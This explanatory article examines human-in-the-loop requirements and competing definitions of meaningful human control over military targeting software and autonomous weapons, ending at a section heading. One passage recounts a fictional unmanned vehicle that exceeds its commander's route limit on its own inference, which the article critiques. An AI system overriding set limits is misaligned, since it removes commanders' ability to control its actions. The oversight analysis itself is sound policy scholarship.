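# Human-in-the-Loop Requirements for Military and Diplomatic Decisions: What Meaningful Human Control Means in Practice

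## What a human-in-the-loop requirement is

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that forbids a machine from taking a consequential step until a person has approved it. In war, that step is usually an attack. The rule is one way of pursuing meaningful human control, a broader demand that people have enough knowledge, time and power over a use of force for the decision to be theirs. Governments and campaigners disagree about what that requires. The same demand arises over nuclear weapons and diplomacy, where the machine only gives advice.

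The approval can be as small as confirming a target that a computer program has picked. In the summer of 2020, soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, were studying satellite images that a program had just scanned. The program had picked out a decommissioned tank as a target and prompted them to confirm it. They judged the choice correct, and the system then instructed a HIMARS, a wheeled rocket launcher, to fire. The rocket destroyed the tank. According to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), this was the first time American soldiers had struck a target that an AI program had located and identified.

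The same corps developed the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, through a series of such exercises. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the software now draws a yellow box around a possible target in live satellite or drone video. The operator selects the target, compares the aircraft or launchers that could strike it by distance, fuel and time, orders the strike, and watches the result, all on one screen. The United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war in Iran.

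### In, on and out of the loop

The soldiers at Fort Liberty were in the loop because the firing message went out only after they had agreed. A person is on the loop when the machine acts unless that person stops it. If no one is in either position, the weapon is fully autonomous, or "out of the loop". When the operator does nothing because she is distracted, undecided or cut off by jamming, a weapon with a human in the loop does not fire, while a weapon with a human on the loop does.

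The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, has its own names for these arrangements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), "semi-autonomous" weapons have a human in the loop, supervised autonomous weapons have one on the loop, and autonomous weapons have a human in neither position. The directive's 2012 version used the term "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped "human", though it still defines an operator as a person.

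A human can be in the loop without approving each shot. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage a specific group of targets that an operator has selected. This class includes some guided missiles that steer themselves after launch. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* considers a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one, and it is hard to say whether the commander's original approval still covers what the swarm does next.

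An inspector cannot tell from a weapon's hardware whether its operator is in the loop or on the loop. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can fly a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each engagement, which would put the operator in the loop. Whether a requirement is met therefore depends on settings and standing orders, which can change quickly.

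In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) accept on-the-loop supervision, in which a person monitors the weapon and can veto its actions, for defences such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoot down incoming shells and missiles and do not aim at people. They doubt that it is adequate for attack. As weapons get faster, the supervisor's veto increasingly becomes a formality. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information shows it is wrong, also gets worse when a person's only task is to override.

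### Weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human input once it has been activated. Anews explains that the person who activates it may not know what it will strike, or when and where. Such a system need not be sophisticated. The Israeli Harpy NG can circle an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to destroy. Amoroso and Tamburrini class it as autonomous under the American definition, although its ability to discriminate is limited.

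A decision support system is software that analyses information or recommends a course of action and leaves the decision to a person. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, classifies the Maven Smart System as one. Much of what such software does is far removed from firing weapons. For example, CSET's *Beyond Targeting* examines its possible use in resupplying ammunition and planning daily air sorties.

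A rule about autonomous weapons can leave out decision support entirely. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems, and on a plain reading the program that found the tank in the 2020 exercise was not one. A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would not have applied either, because the launcher fired at a target that soldiers had confirmed. Yet the program determined which object in the images the soldiers were asked to confirm, and they were much less likely to see anything it failed to flag.

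The software is still subject to regulation. The law of war governs the attack whatever tools went into planning it, and Probasco lists Directive 3000.09 first among the Pentagon policies that guide responsible use of AI. But decision-support software is getting closer to being an autonomous weapon. Janes understands from representatives of Palantir, the company behind Maven's software, that parts of the system can be automated to the point where a person approves a target and the software makes every remaining connection from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier gave that approval on a phone or tablet. The approval is then all that separates decision support from an autonomous weapon, so a drafter who wants to cover both has to attach the rule to the decision to use force, whatever kind of machine contributed to it.

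### The steps of an attack

An attack has six steps: detect, identify, select, approve, engage and assess. Military descriptions divide the sequence into more steps. In the exercises that Probasco observed, soldiers also practised determining a target's location, narrowing the list to lawful targets, ranking them and assigning them to firing units.

Detection means noticing that something is there. Identification means establishing what it is, such as whether a vehicle is a missile launcher or a milk tanker. Software does much of the first pass at both, and CSIS reports that human analysts remain responsible for checking its labels. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview by Hendrix (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson recalls that the first algorithms sent to Somalia marked everything, and that their markings flickered because they processed each frame of video separately.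 The analysts stopped using them. Later, one algorithm found a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had spotted. The team also had to choose between marking people with a box and marking them with a blob, which might hide whatever they carried on their shoulder, information that someone later in the process could need.

Selection is choosing what to attack and with which weapon. Maven can rank the available aircraft and launchers at this stage. Approval is the authorised person's yes or no. Engagement is the firing. Assessment is finding out what the strike hit, which informs the decision whether to strike again.

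Attacks must comply with three principles of international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to spare civilians, including verifying the target, choosing means that do less harm, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to be different from what they believed.

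Judging whether an attack is lawful takes more than a correct label for the target. The label "tank" helps with distinction, but it doesn't show whether the crew is trying to surrender. Proportionality requires an estimate of military advantage, which no image contains. The duty to take precautions continues after a commander approves the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the example of an enemy who moves a mobile radar next to a school or hospital while a Harpy is already overhead. The attack about to happen would then differ from the one the commander approved in good faith.

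### What the human decision is for

People have different reasons for wanting a human to decide, which Amoroso and Tamburrini sort into three roles. The person should catch errors (the "fail-safe actor"), be answerable for the attack (the "accountability attractor"), and ensure that a human rather than a machine decides who dies (the "moral agency enactor").

The first purpose of human review is to catch machine errors, including some that people would not make. Testers have made image-recognition systems mistake a school bus for an ostrich and a turtle for a rifle. Tech Brew reports that in American military testing, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time as of 2024, compared with about 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures are old for software that changes every few months, and they measure object identification, not wrongful strikes, but they can illustrate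 how review works. The catch rate is the share of a machine's wrong recommendations that the human reviewer rejects. If 40 of 100 recommendations are wrong, a human in the loop with a catch rate of 90 per cent lets 4 through, while one with a catch rate of 25 per cent lets 30 through.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine might one day follow the law of war better than soldiers do, since it feels no fear or anger. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that a machine could perform better than people on average and still make a disastrous mistake that a person would have avoided. They are right, but a human reviewer can also reject good recommendations. As far as mistakes are concerned, the case for human approval depends on whether reviewers prevent more harm by catching bad recommendations than they cause by rejecting good ones, and only testing can establish that.

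To hold an individual answerable under international criminal law, a court generally has to find that they acted with intent or knowledge. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians in a way that would be a war crime had a soldier done it, the commander can plead that nobody could have predicted the machine's behaviour, and the programmer that nobody could have tested it for every battlefield. Both may be telling the truth, in which case no one is guilty. The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks the worry goes away if a conscientious commander uses such weapons only where the weapons can recognise the conditions that make killing permissible. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that commanders often cannot predict this on a crowded, shifting battlefield. Their argument also applies to approval steps. If guilt depends on knowledge, an operator who approves a target without any means of knowing what it is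 may not be guilty, even though investigators can identify who gave the approval.

If a machine never erred, both arguments would lose most of their force, but the argument from respect would remain. The philosopher Robert Sparrow holds that a decision to kill must be compatible with acknowledging the victim as a person, and that when a weapon picks the target, in a sense no one has decided that this person should die. His argument applies to enemy soldiers as much as to civilians. Burri objects that a robot following its program shows no disrespect, just as a lion shows none to its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini think Burri's view reduces killing to checking whether the target is legitimate, and leaves out the judgement whether to take or spare a life. No experiment will settle this disagreement, but anyone who sides with Burri needs some other reason to require human approval for a machine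 that has proved reliable.

One approval can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Manson describes an army artillery targeter, sceptical at first, who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as targets appeared on his screen, with little information about why the software had flagged them. GZERO Media (2026), which carries her account, adds that the system went from processing about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it included large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The targeter can be held to account, at least on paper, but his clicking is a weak check on errors and seems to involve little acknowledgement of the people targeted. An analyst who carefully corrects labels, but has no authority over the strike and leaves no record, catches errors without making anyone answerable. A commander who studies a file for an hour and then approves an attack based on false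 intelligence takes full responsibility but fails to catch the error.

Officials tend to describe the decision as a single act. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that humans always make the final decision on whether to engage a target, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. That can be true of the man clicking "accept", but it doesn't specify how long each decision takes. Probasco found that army leaders hoped to make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. Split evenly among a targeting cell of twenty people, about the size of the one she describes, that would give each person 72 seconds per decision. Amoroso and Tamburrini insist that human control must fulfil all three roles in every case, but a requirement worded only as "a human shall approve" does not ensure that it fulfils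 any of them.

### When the machine only advises

Nuclear and diplomatic decisions may not involve an autonomous weapon at all. Software might report that missiles appear to be on their way, estimate what a rival government intends, or draft the reply to an ultimatum, and a president or minister then decides. Present targeting software is already close to this. According to CSIS, a former chief technology officer of Maven told Manson that large language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action, which is also what a leader asks of advisers in a crisis. Security experts in China and the United States have already called for guardrails on military AI that extend to nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

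A leader who receives a recommendation is in much the same position as the soldiers at Fort Liberty. A person or a system has already decided what to show and what to leave out, and the leader has to judge the result in the time left. The purposes of the requirement carry over with some changes. The error to catch may be a false warning or a misread signal. Answerability is mostly political, owed to voters, allies and the other government, since the law of targeting does not cover diplomatic notes. The people with a claim to a human decision may be the population of a city, none of whom will have been marked on a screen.

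## What the definitions of meaningful human control demand

In March 2013 the British government told Parliament that its weapons would always operate under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, its own Ministry of Defence had reasoned that once a drone could search an area for a type of target and report back, letting it fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step. The ministry thought this would be entirely legal if the software could apply the law's principles. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, compared the two statements and pressed the government to explain what it meant by control. The group proposed the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

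Researchers and campaigners have since produced several definitions. Each can serve as a test if one asks what it requires, who must meet that requirement and when, and what evidence would prove that they had.

### A judgement for every attack

Article 36's original definition of meaningful human control has three conditions. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, the purpose of the mission, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and why any specific object has come up as a target. The operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Someone will always set some parameters for a weapon's mission, but Article 36 considers that insufficient on its own.

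Later that year, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) applied the idea to weapons already in service. It describes artillery shells, such as the SMArt 155, that use sensors to search the ground for something like the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and strike the first object that matches. The commander decides where the shell will search shortly before firing it, and has no influence afterwards. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus could also match. She exercises control by knowing what sets the sensors off, and by limiting the search area and time so that she can know what else is there. Someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on has no such control, even though he is in the loop.

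Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, extended the list to four elements:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent to the people who use it.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context.
- A person acts while the information is still relevant, and there is a way to intervene in time.
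- People are accountable to a certain standard.

Different people have to meet these conditions at different times. Designers, buyers and trainers deal with the technology before a war starts. The commander needs the information and has to make the judgement at the time of the attack. Courts and superiors enforce accountability afterwards, though the prospect of being held accountable should make people more careful beforehand. An inspector would want test results from conditions like those of the attack, a record of what the commander knew about the area and how old that knowledge was, proof that an order to stop would arrive in time, and the name of the person who would answer for a mistake.

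The argument for requiring human control over each attack comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of hostilities, which places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Article 36 (2016) infers that a person must make a legal judgement about each attack on a specific military objective, in the circumstances at the time, and that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new judgement. If commanders judged only whole operations, they could find an operation lawful on balance even though some of its strikes were unlawful.

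As Article 36 acknowledges, this argument has a gap because the law does not say how large an attack can be. One attack may involve several strikes on several objects. Treating a group of fighting vehicles as one objective might be reasonable if the commander knows the bounded area they are in. It stops being reasonable at some point as the vehicles spread out over ground she knows less about, but nobody has fixed that point. Article 36 says only that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer time means less control, because people and vehicles come and go and the commander's own intentions may change. A large stretch of sea may still be easier to understand than a small stretch of land.

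Campaigners have become more specific about timing since then. In a statement to the UN talks in May 2025, Human Rights Watch said that people should exercise control at the time of the attack rather than long before it, because whether civilian harm is excessive can change quickly. It added that the value of a kill switch depends on how long the operator has to use it. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) likewise warns against treating deactivation as a solution in itself. Users must also understand what will trigger the weapon. Article 36 no longer thinks any amount of control is enough for autonomous weapons that target people, and wants a complete ban on them.

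### Informed decisions with existing weapons

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that any usable definition has to account for how people have used weapons up to now. A fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. Everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers, and computers then guide the missile. Horowitz and Scharre think the pilot still has meaningful human control.

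Their definition has three components. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. Third, the weapon has been designed and tested to be controllable, and the operators have been trained to control it. The first two apply to the operator at the moment of use, and the third to the whole organisation, mostly beforehand. Test reports and training records would be evidence for the third. For the other two, an investigator would have to reconstruct what the operator knew when she fired, which is easier if the system saves what was on her screen.

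The third component addresses a risk separate from accountability and moral responsibility. A soldier who misidentifies a target makes one mistake, whereas a faulty autonomous weapon could select and attack many wrong targets before anyone stops it. Militaries don't usually want weapons they can't control, but Horowitz and Scharre think one desperate for an advantage might accept more of this risk than others would.

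Their definition is more permissive than Article 36's partly because the two have different purposes. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish two schools of thought. The first treats meaningful human control as a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can comply with existing law. The second treats it as an additional requirement, so a weapon that could obey every existing rule would still be illegal without it. Horowitz and Scharre are close to the first school, since they hold that the concept should fundamentally help ensure compliance with the law. They also ask what problem the second school sees remaining once a weapon can satisfy distinction and proportionality. Article 36 answers that machines don't apply law. A machine carries out a process, and only the human who planned the attack can judge whether using that process is lawful.

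The appeal to existing practice is the weaker part of Horowitz and Scharre's case. Air forces have fired missiles on sensor data for decades, which shows that states accept the practice. That matters for a treaty, but it doesn't show that pilots in that position have enough control. Roff and Moyes list the role of current practice among the questions still open to negotiation. The pilot example also favours Horowitz and Scharre's case, because civilians are unlikely to be near a radar contact at high altitude.

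### Tracking and tracing

In their 2018 paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, of Delft University of Technology, start from moral responsibility and build on the theory of "guidance control" developed by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, summarise the theory as two conditions. The person must act through a mechanism that recognises and responds to reasons for and against the action, and that mechanism must be the person's own. Someone whose hand jerks in a seizure fails the first condition, and someone acting on an urge implanted by another person fails the second.

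Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these into conditions for machines. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that matter to those reasons. "System" here includes the people and procedures around the machine. If a commander would hold fire because a school bus has pulled up beside the target, the system tracks her reasons only if the bus's arrival stops the attack, however many devices are between her and the explosion.

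The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects. We judge a drunk driver in the same way. He may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because of what he knew when he started drinking. The person who meets the condition could be a commander minutes before the attack or a designer years earlier.

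Neither condition requires a human in the loop. A machine that reliably stopped for the bus could meet the tracking condition with nobody watching, while an operator who approves everything contributes nothing to tracking because they would approve whatever the facts were. An inspector could test tracking by presenting the system and its operators with pairs of cases that differ in one morally important fact, such as a child near the target or a crew trying to surrender, and seeing whether the outcome changes. To check tracing, the inspector could ask the responsible person how the system fails and what consequences they would face if it did.

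Such trials would cover only the facts the testers thought of. Applying the condition also requires deciding whose reasons count, because a designer, a commander and a civilian under the flight path may want the weapon to respond to different things. No sensor can detect some of the relevant reasons, such as a target's current value to the campaign. The account is useful for exposing approvals that change nothing, but it is harder to use for certifying that a weapon is acceptable.

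### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) wrote *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* for the people who would have to draft the rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) produced the report with SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The report argues that the problem arises because the environment, not the user, triggers an autonomous weapon's strikes, and it sorts the remedies into three types.

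Controls on the weapon's parameters of use restrict what kinds of target it may attack, for how long, over what area and with what effects, and include ways to switch it off or make it fail safely. Controls on the environment keep the weapon away from civilians, either by using it only where there are none or by keeping them out while it is in use. Controls through human-machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon and intervene when necessary. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that all three types are needed in combination. Legally, the user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects and be able to limit them as required. They add that ethics may require more, especially for weapons aimed at people.

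These duties fall mainly on the person using the weapon, though she can only set limits that the designers have made possible. Most of these duties are easy to check. Someone can read and test the settings for the time limit and the boundary of the search area. Surveillance can show whether civilians are present, and an exercise can show whether a supervisor can stop the weapon before it strikes. "Reasonable certainty" is harder to check, but a commander could write down the effects she expects before each use, and her superiors could compare them with what the weapon hit.

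Human Rights Watch objects to relying on a weapon's surroundings to make it safe. Supporters of cluster munitions used to say they would be safe against tanks in a desert, but states that acquired them repeatedly used them in cities and towns. This is a good argument against allowing a weapon on the assumption that everyone will use it only in empty places. It is less persuasive against the environmental controls when they are conditions on each use, because a commander who fires into a town breaks the rule.

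### Two attacks compared

A commander might release a loitering munition, a circling attack drone like the Harpy, to search a 10 km by 10 km square for two hours and strike the first radar whose signal matches one on its stored list. According to that morning's reports, there are enemy air-defence radars somewhere in the square. She can recall the munition by radio unless the enemy jams the link.

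Software recommends bombing a house where it has located a named enemy fighter. An operator has 20 seconds to approve the strike. Her screen shows the man's name, a picture of the house and a colleague's estimate of how many civilians are inside, but not why the software classified him as a fighter.

| Definition | Munition searching for radars | Named target approved in 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
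| Article 36, 2013 | Fails on information: at release there is no specific object whose selection anyone could explain to the commander. | Fails on information until the screen shows why the software picked this man. |
| Roff and Moyes | Doubtful. A well-tested seeker counts in its favour; the large area, the two hours and the vulnerable radio link count against it. | Doubtful. A specific target and a small area count in its favour; the opaque software and the short time count against it. |
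| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes if the commander knows enough about the square to judge the attack lawful, and if the testing and training are adequate. | Passes if the estimate and the identification are good enough to judge the attack lawful, on the same proviso. |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Passes tracing if the commander understands the munition. Fails tracking wherever civilians may come close to a radar. | Passes tracking only if a worse estimate would change her answer. Fails tracing if nobody involved understands how the software picks people. |
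| Boulanin and colleagues | Passes over empty desert with a working link. Fails over a town. | Mostly outside the test, because a person chose the target, the time and the place. |

The definitions give different results for this munition because they differ on whether knowing the type of target is enough. Horowitz and Scharre, and Boulanin and colleagues, can accept a commander who knows that the weapon will hit some radar and that any radar it could find in the area is a lawful target. Article 36 holds that the law requires a judgement about a specific objective. The munition destroys itself on its first target, so it cannot go on to a second attack, but the group would still ask whether "whichever radar is transmitting in these 100 square kilometres" is specific enough.

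Shrinking the search would narrow the disagreement. Halving the side of the square to 5 km and the time to one hour would cut the exposure from 200 square-kilometre-hours to 25. This measure is crude, since one busy road matters more than a large area of sand. But a commander can watch the smaller square for an hour much more easily than she can watch the original one, and at some size even Article 36 might accept that she is attacking something she knows about, as it might with the group of vehicles.

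The definitions differ on what the 20 seconds for approval are for, and none sets a minimum time. Horowitz and Scharre's pilot manages with less, so for them the short time cannot be decisive by itself. Article 36 elsewhere describes meaningful human control as a process of legal decision-making and "deliberative moral reasoning" for each attack, and it is difficult to deliberate about a house full of people in 20 seconds. Much depends on how much review came before the approval. If analysts spent two days establishing who the man was and a lawyer reviewed the file, the operator is only confirming that nothing has changed, but if the software produced the name a minute ago, the 20 seconds are the only time anyone spends considering the attack.

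A rule that only required a human in the loop would forbid the munition and permit the approval. Two of the five definitions would reverse both results if the munition were used over an empty desert with a working radio link. The commander would know what her weapon does and that nobody else is around, while the operator has a specific target but almost no way to tell whether it is the right one.

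### Whether the term is too vague to apply

None of the five definitions gives a figure in seconds or kilometres either, and critics say this makes the term useless. Horowitz and Scharre feared that without a clear definition "meaningful human control" would remain a pleasant-sounding catchphrase. People might think they had settled the question when they had only shifted the argument to the word "meaningful". At worst, an undefined term in an international agreement could lead to bad policy.

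Article 36 replies that the critics are fixated on the adjective. "Appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" would each leave open what kind of control is required. The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" has the same problem. The group says that "meaningful" only marks what states have to define, and in a later paper it calls the whole phrase a placeholder.

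That is a fair answer about the word, but Roff and Moyes concede the main point. They accept that it may be hard to specify how much predictability or information is enough, and that where to draw the line is a political choice, which someone who has to judge a particular weapon cannot wait for.

The definitions agree on more than the objection suggests. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that two earlier reviews, by Merel Ekelhof in 2019 and Amanda Eklund in 2020, found four common characteristics: the operator has the training and information to make a sound decision; the operator has an effective way to intervene, with enough time to understand what is happening; the weapon has been well designed and extensively tested; and a framework of accountability covers the weapon's whole life. A drafter can use these as headings and set specific requirements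 for each kind of weapon: the largest search area, the maximum age of the intelligence, what the screen has to show, and the shortest time allowed for an approval. A weapon can then fail the test, which is impossible if the rule requires only that control be "meaningful".

The concept's vagueness was also useful. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*, delegations from 87 countries attended the first UN meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, and much of the discussion was about meaningful human control. Five of the countries (Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland) strongly backed a rule that people must control each individual attack. Boulanin and colleagues credit the concept of meaningful human control with shifting attention from the technology, whose definition states could argue about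 indefinitely, to the role of people in using force. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in its 2014 paper *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that the concept was intuitively appealing even without a precise definition.

The agreement was shallow, though. Participants at a 2014 ICRC expert meeting recognised that human control over selecting and attacking targets was important, but they were less clear about what would make it meaningful. A phrase that each government can read in its own way helps to start a negotiation, but it is a poor basis for a final agreement because a state can sign it without changing anything it does. The UN draft has since switched to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which also needs someone to specify what each context requires.

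### Control spread across an organisation

Ekelhof, a Dutch researcher, has studied how armed forces plan air strikes. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) she argues that the debate concentrates on one person and one machine at the moment of firing, whereas many people share control in a modern military. Intelligence staff identify the target, planners choose the weapon, specialists estimate the civilian harm, lawyers advise and a commander approves. The pilot may then release a guided bomb, perhaps through cloud, at coordinates supplied by others. If meaningful human control required the pilot to have all the relevant knowledge, much ordinary bombing would not meet the requirement.

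Her description is accurate, and it is a problem for any definition that covers only the last person in the chain. Roff and Moyes had partly allowed for it by expecting different people to act at different points, some maintaining the weapon and others producing information about its surroundings. But they insist that human control over the attack be present at the tactical level, the lowest level at which someone must apply legal judgement. A general who orders a campaign does not thereby control each strike in it. Article 36 adds that, whoever gathered the information, knowledge of the aim, the weapon and the context must be brought together at some point so that someone can make an informed judgement.

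The two views lead to different judgments about the operator with 20 seconds. On Ekelhof's view, she may be an acceptable last step in a well-run process, and an inspector would need to look beyond her screen. On Roff and Moyes's view, the inspector still has to find someone who knew who the man was, what the bomb would do and who else was in the house, and who could have stopped the strike. There may have been no such person. The analyst may have trusted the software, the lawyer the analyst and the operator the lawyer, so that everyone performed their task correctly but no one checked the identification.

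Hepworth and colleagues go further than Ekelhof and dismiss the accountability gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads up to the deployment of a weapon. Investigators will therefore find people to question, but it's possible that none of them knew enough to be responsible for the particular death. Distributed control is therefore a reason to inspect the whole chain, and to record what each person in it checked and what they passed on without checking.

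### Command in place of control

Hepworth and colleagues in Australia want to replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". Their proposal adapts mission command, a practice of Prussian origin in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them work out how. The machine would receive the commander's intent and limits on its authority, and would act on its own within those limits. The philosopher Kate Devitt introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 with a somewhat different idea. She proposed "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients state beforehand what treatment they would accept.

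They give three reasons for preferring command. Constant supervision needs a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam. Waiting for a human loses the speed that armies want from these machines. And armed forces already assign responsibility through command, so rules written in those terms would fit their practices and law.

A fictional example shows how this would work. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital on an unmanned vehicle. She chooses one of three routes, tells the vehicle to prioritise concealment over speed, and orders it to report if it becomes too exposed or if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. Dust slows the vehicle and adds 2 to 3 per cent, which is within its authority, so it continues. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7 per cent, so the vehicle sends a request for permission, but the message doesn't get through.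 It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when she hears of it.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as the kind of initiative one would expect from a good human subordinate. But it also shows that the proposal gives up some of the commander's control, because the machine overrode her limit as soon as the limit began to matter, based on its own inference about what she wanted. That is probably the right outcome for a medical evacuation. If the vehicle had been choosing whether to fire at a car that didn't quite fit its orders, her approval would have come after the people in the car were dead.

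Hepworth and colleagues' case against meaningful human control also depends on a demanding definition of it, in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene in them. Horowitz and Scharre require neither for a missile in flight. Roff and Moyes require a way to intervene in time, but allow that "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days and that another system might intervene. A system can meet the tracking and tracing conditions without any supervision. These definitions of meaningful human control already allow most of the flexibility that Hepworth and colleagues want.

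Command adds a written order that someone can inspect. For the loitering munition, the order would state the type of radar, the boundaries of the square, the two hours and the circumstances in which the munition must request approval or return, and investigators could compare it with what happened. Article 36 said in 2013 that this was not sufficient, because setting a mission's parameters was not yet control. The order would be much stronger if the munition lost its authority to attack, and had to break off, whenever it could not reach its commander.

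## What states have and have not agreed in the UN talks

No treaty specifies how much control people must keep over autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed the subject since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols deal with mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new rule. They agreed on guiding principles in 2019 and on the "elements" of a possible instrument in September 2026. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to develop it.

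These texts create no new legal duties. Someone writing a requirement can still borrow from them, but needs to know which words states accepted and what those states said the words meant.

### From guiding principles to a draft

SIPRI records that the parties adopted the eleven guiding principles in November 2019, on the recommendation of their Group of Governmental Experts. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the principles stress that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people cannot delegate responsibility for obeying it to a machine. The United States helped to draft the principles and has cited them since. They don't settle what a person must know or do before using a weapon, so a government can accept them without changing how it approves attacks.

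In 2023 the parties gave the Group the more specific task of formulating, by consensus, the elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a "rolling text" in 2024, and delegations argued over it for the next two years.

### What the December 2025 draft required

The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (2025) from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) opens with a warning that no part of it has consensus until all of it does.

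The draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if someone set the type of target in advance. It therefore covers the loitering munition that searches a square for radars. It does not cover the system whose operator has 20 seconds to approve a strike on a named man, because she intervenes between the software's choice and the attack. Applying the draft's provisions to decision support would require a wider scope.

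The central provision is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed for the use and effects of these weapons to comply with international law. States should ensure it through measures that include the following:

- The people responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. To that end they limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements the weapon can carry out by itself.
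- The weapon operates inside a defined perimeter and only against military objects.
- Someone can deactivate it in time, "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- It cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
- It operates under a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations that apply.

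This list is close to the controls on a weapon's use and surroundings that Boulanin and colleagues recommended. It contains no figures, so a search of 100 square kilometres for two hours and a search of one square kilometre for ten minutes both count as limited. Article 36 wanted a new human judgement for each attack, but the list allows a weapon to make several attacks as long as somebody has capped the number.

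The "and/or" is a weakness because a munition that destroys itself after two hours satisfies the wording even if jamming has cut its radio link. If a school bus pulled up beside the radar in the first ten minutes, the commander could not stop the attack. Drafters who want a person to be able to call off an attack should require both the recall and the timer, and should specify what the weapon does when it loses contact.

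Under the draft's separate provisions on operators, states should test the weapons in realistic simulations and train operators and commanders, so that they understand what the weapons can do and how they fail. States should also provide interfaces that people can understand, and prevent automation bias "as much as possible". These provisions would suit a targeting screen at least as well as an autonomous weapon. The draft gives no way of measuring whether the training has worked.

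The draft's firmer provisions would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if the user cannot anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. They would also have states refrain from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with that law, with a small exception for training and for developing countermeasures.

### What changed by September 2026

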